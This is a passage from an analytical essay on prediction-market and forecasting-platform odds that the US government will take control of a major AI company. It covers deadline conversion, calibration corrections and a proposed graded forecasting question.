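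Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance of a clear takeover and a 20% chance of a disputed case. If disputes resolve No, a Yes contract is worth 30 cents. If they resolve Yes, it is worth 50 cents. If disputed contracts pay the last traded price *p*, the fair price solves *p* = 0.30 + 0.20*p*, which gives 37.5 cents. So the same beliefs about what the government will do can produce prices 20 cents apart.

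### Matching the deadlines

If the yearly risk is constant and an event has a chance *P* of happening over *t* years, its chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*T*/*t*). In November 2025, Metaculus's 20% forecast of government control before 2029 had a little under 3.2 years left. Extending the deadline by a year gives 1 − 0.80^(4.2/3.2), or about 25% before 2030.

| Question | Odds as read | Odds before 2030 |
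|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company (Metaculus) | 20% before 2029, November 2025 | 25% |
| Control of any AI company (Metaculus) | 23% before 2029, June 2026 | 30% |
| Ownership or control of a major lab (Manifold) | 23% before 2029, September 2025 | 29% |
| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | 14% by the end of 2027, April 2026 | 28% |
| Control of OpenAI (Manifold) | 21% before 2030, February 2026 | 21% |
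| Operational control of any private AI company (Kalshi) | 40% before 2030, June 2026 | 40% |

The odds on several of the control questions are much closer together than they first looked, and some are too close. The odds for Anthropic alone nearly equal the odds for any AI company, when they should be clearly lower. The Anthropic odds came from four traders who had exchanged 150 mana, and the conversion more than doubles the period they cover.

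Kalshi's price was between 37% and 43% for most of the spring of 2026, well above the 25% from Metaculus's autumn forecast.

### What could explain Kalshi's higher price

The gap is smaller when the readings are from the same month. Metaculus's 23% on June 4, 2026 converts to 30%, compared with 40% on Kalshi. News since the earlier reading, such as the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, may account for the five-point increase.

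The constant-risk assumption could explain the other ten points. If there is a 23% chance of government control before 2029, the two forecasts agree when the chance in 2029 is 22%, because the chance of no government control through 2029 is then 0.77 × 0.78, or 0.60. A 22% risk is a little more than twice the yearly average before then. Such an increase isn't absurd, since AI will probably be much more powerful by 2029 and a new president will take office that January. But nothing suggests that Kalshi's traders were thinking about 2029 in particular.

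Kalshi's wording should make its odds lower than Metaculus's, so looser wording is a poor explanation for why they are higher. Kalshi's "operational control" sounds narrower than Metaculus's "control", and Kalshi's contract covers only private companies. The exception is a disputed case, in which Kalshi could pay Yes holders something even without a clear takeover.

Thin trading is more convincing. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured how far Kalshi's prices were from the frequency of the events, using a slope that would be 1 if prices were neither too cautious nor too extreme. For political contracts with more than a month to run, the slope was 1.73, which means that prices were much too close to 50%. Applying it takes three steps:

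1. Convert the 40% price to log-odds: ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405.
2. Multiply by the slope: −0.405 × 1.73 = −0.70.
3. Convert back to a probability, which gives about 33%.

That correction would remove most of the gap. It is rough because it ignores any general bias toward Yes or No, and few of the contracts in the data were years from resolving. The study also found a steeper slope for large political trades on Kalshi, so big bets didn't make the prices more accurate.

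The platforms also combine opinions differently. Metaculus reports the median forecast. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a result that, under some assumptions, a market price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's money. Suppose five people think the chance is 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 80%. The median is 20% and the average is 35%. Kalshi's price could therefore be higher than Metaculus's forecast even if the same people used both sites, as long as a few of them gave much higher odds than the rest.

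Compression toward 50% and this difference between medians and averages are enough to explain the gap, so the gap is weak evidence that Kalshi's traders know something Metaculus's forecasters don't. For control before 2030, 30% therefore seems a better estimate than 40%.

### From conditional to unconditional odds

The 34% in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is conditional on AIR-10 first appearing in the United States by the end of 2035. To compare it with a market price, a reader has to multiply it by the chance of that happening. The workshop didn't forecast that chance, but if it were 60%, the joint probability would be 0.34 × 0.60, or about 20%. At 30% it would be about 10%, and at 90% about 31%.

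On the same assumption, the workshop's 4% for nationalization falls to 2.4%, even further from Manifold's 47% for hard nationalization. The condition alone changes the workshop's figure by less than two points, so most of the difference must come from who answered or from the workshop question's added requirement that the takeover happen during the project that builds the first AIR-10.

The 20% estimate also covers the period through 2035, while most of the markets end by 2030. If half of the 60% falls before 2030, simple multiplication gives about 10% by then. The true figure is probably lower, because several participants thought an early AIR-10 would leave the government too little time to organize a project.

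The 20% leaves out state AGI projects that fail, finish second, or take over a lab after the first AIR-10 exists, so it is not the total chance of such a project.

### How accurate forecasts are several years ahead

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI nationalization, so evidence of forecasters' accuracy has to come from other subjects, and old forecasts often can't provide it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that many old long-range predictions were too imprecise to score, and that checking others depended on information that was private or no longer available.

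In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analyzed probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The score on five-year border questions, the easiest of the border questions, was 0.86.

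These results are impressive, but AUC measures only how well forecasters rank events by likelihood. Someone who halved all their probabilities would get the same score. Good long-range forecasters may therefore know which AI company the government is most likely to take over, but not whether the chance is 20% or 40%. The follow-up also suggests that the questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments, because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly. AI policy changes faster. In 2026 the government went from its first order against a released model to something like a licensing system in about four months.

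AI progress has also surprised forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and on a mathematics test the true result was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. This is a mild reason to trust Metaculus, although a test score a year or two away is much easier to forecast than a president's decision in 2029. If forecasters still underestimate how fast AI will improve, they may also expect the government to act later than it will.

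Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before a market closed, but prices for distant events were biased toward 50%. Maresca, summarizing the study, gives the bias as 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Maresca tried to measure how much of this comes from locked-up money. AI traders bet on events with a known probability, with payouts after either four days or two years. The longer wait made prices less accurate by only 0.72 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of that loss and raised the share of wealth traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. AI traders may be more rational than people, so the real effect could be larger. But the experiment also gave traders the same information for both waits, while real traders know less about distant events. The effect of locked-up money could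 therefore be small even if the larger bias that Page and Clemen reported is real.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) tests a way to correct for the wait until payout, which is to divide a contract's price by the price of a nearly certain dollar paid on the same date. If that dollar costs 95 cents, a 38-cent contract implies 40%. This correction raises the estimate. For contracts below 50 cents, correcting for compression toward 50% lowers it, so the two adjustments partly cancel. The paper also warns that little-traded markets with distant payout dates may have wide gaps between buy and sell quotes, or quotes that are out of date, and a formula can't correct an outdated price.

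Thin markets can move a lot even when the event is only months away. Kalshi's contract on a stake in OpenAI fell from 40% to 26% on June 9, 2026, then rose from 24% to 44% the next day, according to Octagon AI. Octagon AI attributes the rise mainly to news that was five days old, which isn't convincing. Someone who checked the price once that week could have seen 24% or 44%.

### Writing better questions

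Better wording would let readers compare forecasts. Steptoe advises exchanges to define key terms, name the sources that settle a contract, limit their own discretion, and test the wording against edge cases before trading opens. The table tests the ten questions against five such cases, and half of the questions fail at least one.

Questions with graded outcomes would help most. Forecasters answering a yes-or-no question about "control" have to decide how much government involvement counts, and they decide differently. If they instead spread their probability over several levels, from a single government order up to full ownership, readers could see whether two forecasters disagree about what the government will do or only about what "control" means.

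Naming the legal instrument also reduces disputes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* covers one kind of measure and has a deadline of July 31, 2026. But narrow questions can miss the event people care about. The title refers to restrictions on frontier model "development", while the June order restricted access to finished models. A good question should name the likely laws and count any other law with the same effect.

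An expert panel can settle cases that the rules don't foresee, though it can't help much when the evidence is secret. A panel would have been useful in the dispute over whether the Pentagon had really designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Forecasters should know the members and the voting rule in advance, because otherwise they also have to predict who will judge.

Short-term questions give forecasters feedback while it is still useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, though it calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem.

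A short-term question can also be linked to the long-term one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress requires licenses for frontier models by the end of 2027. A forecaster gives government control before 2030 a 60% chance if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast should be 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 28%. At the end of 2027, everyone will know whether Congress has required licenses, and so whether the forecaster should raise or lower that 28%.

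The benefit is probably modest. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people with very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe looked for shorter-term questions that would bring them closer together. One of the best was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap by 2030. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if their condition isn't met. Metaculus users predicted when AI would be able to develop AI software, both if the US restricted computing power before 2026 and if it didn't. The US imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast.

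### A draft question

A better question about control might be "What is the highest level of control the US federal government will gain over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI before January 1, 2030?"

| Level | What must happen to at least one company |
|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing below happens |
| 1. Single order | A binding order makes it supply a model, or stops it from releasing or selling one |
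| 2. Standing permission | It legally needs federal approval before it trains or releases each new frontier model |
| 3. Direction | For at least 90 days, officials can replace its chief executive or decide what it trains |
| 4. Ownership | The government holds more than half of its voting shares |

The rules would be:

- Only events after the question opens count.
- An order can rely on the DPA, export-control law, emergency powers or any other law. Requests, threats and powers that a company grants in a voluntary contract don't count.
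- An order counts once it takes effect, even if a court later blocks it.
- Five panelists, whom the organizers name before the question opens, settle disputes by majority vote, using evidence public by March 31, 2030. If the evidence doesn't establish a level, they choose the next one down that it does.

Of the five cases, the stake and the contract are level 0, the supply order and the release ban are level 1, and the late takeover is level 4. Stakes below 50% need a separate question, because ownership without control is a different event. The organizers could also run the same question with a deadline at the end of 2027 to give forecasters an early score.

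Suppose a forecaster gives the five levels 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. That implies a 65% chance of at least one binding order, a 15% chance of direction or ownership, and a 5% chance of majority ownership. Any of these three figures could appear in a headline as the odds of "government control", but a forecast covering all five levels gives the reader all three.

Some problems remain. A secret order would count only if it became public in time. If a company obeyed a request because officials had privately threatened it, the question would stay at level 0 even though the government got what it wanted. The panel would have to decide whether the licensing system Conner describes creates a legal duty or just strong pressure, perhaps without seeing the framework. Level 4 is also unclear for Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. If the government took over the lab without buying a majority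 of Alphabet's votes, the panel would have to decide whether that was ownership or only direction.
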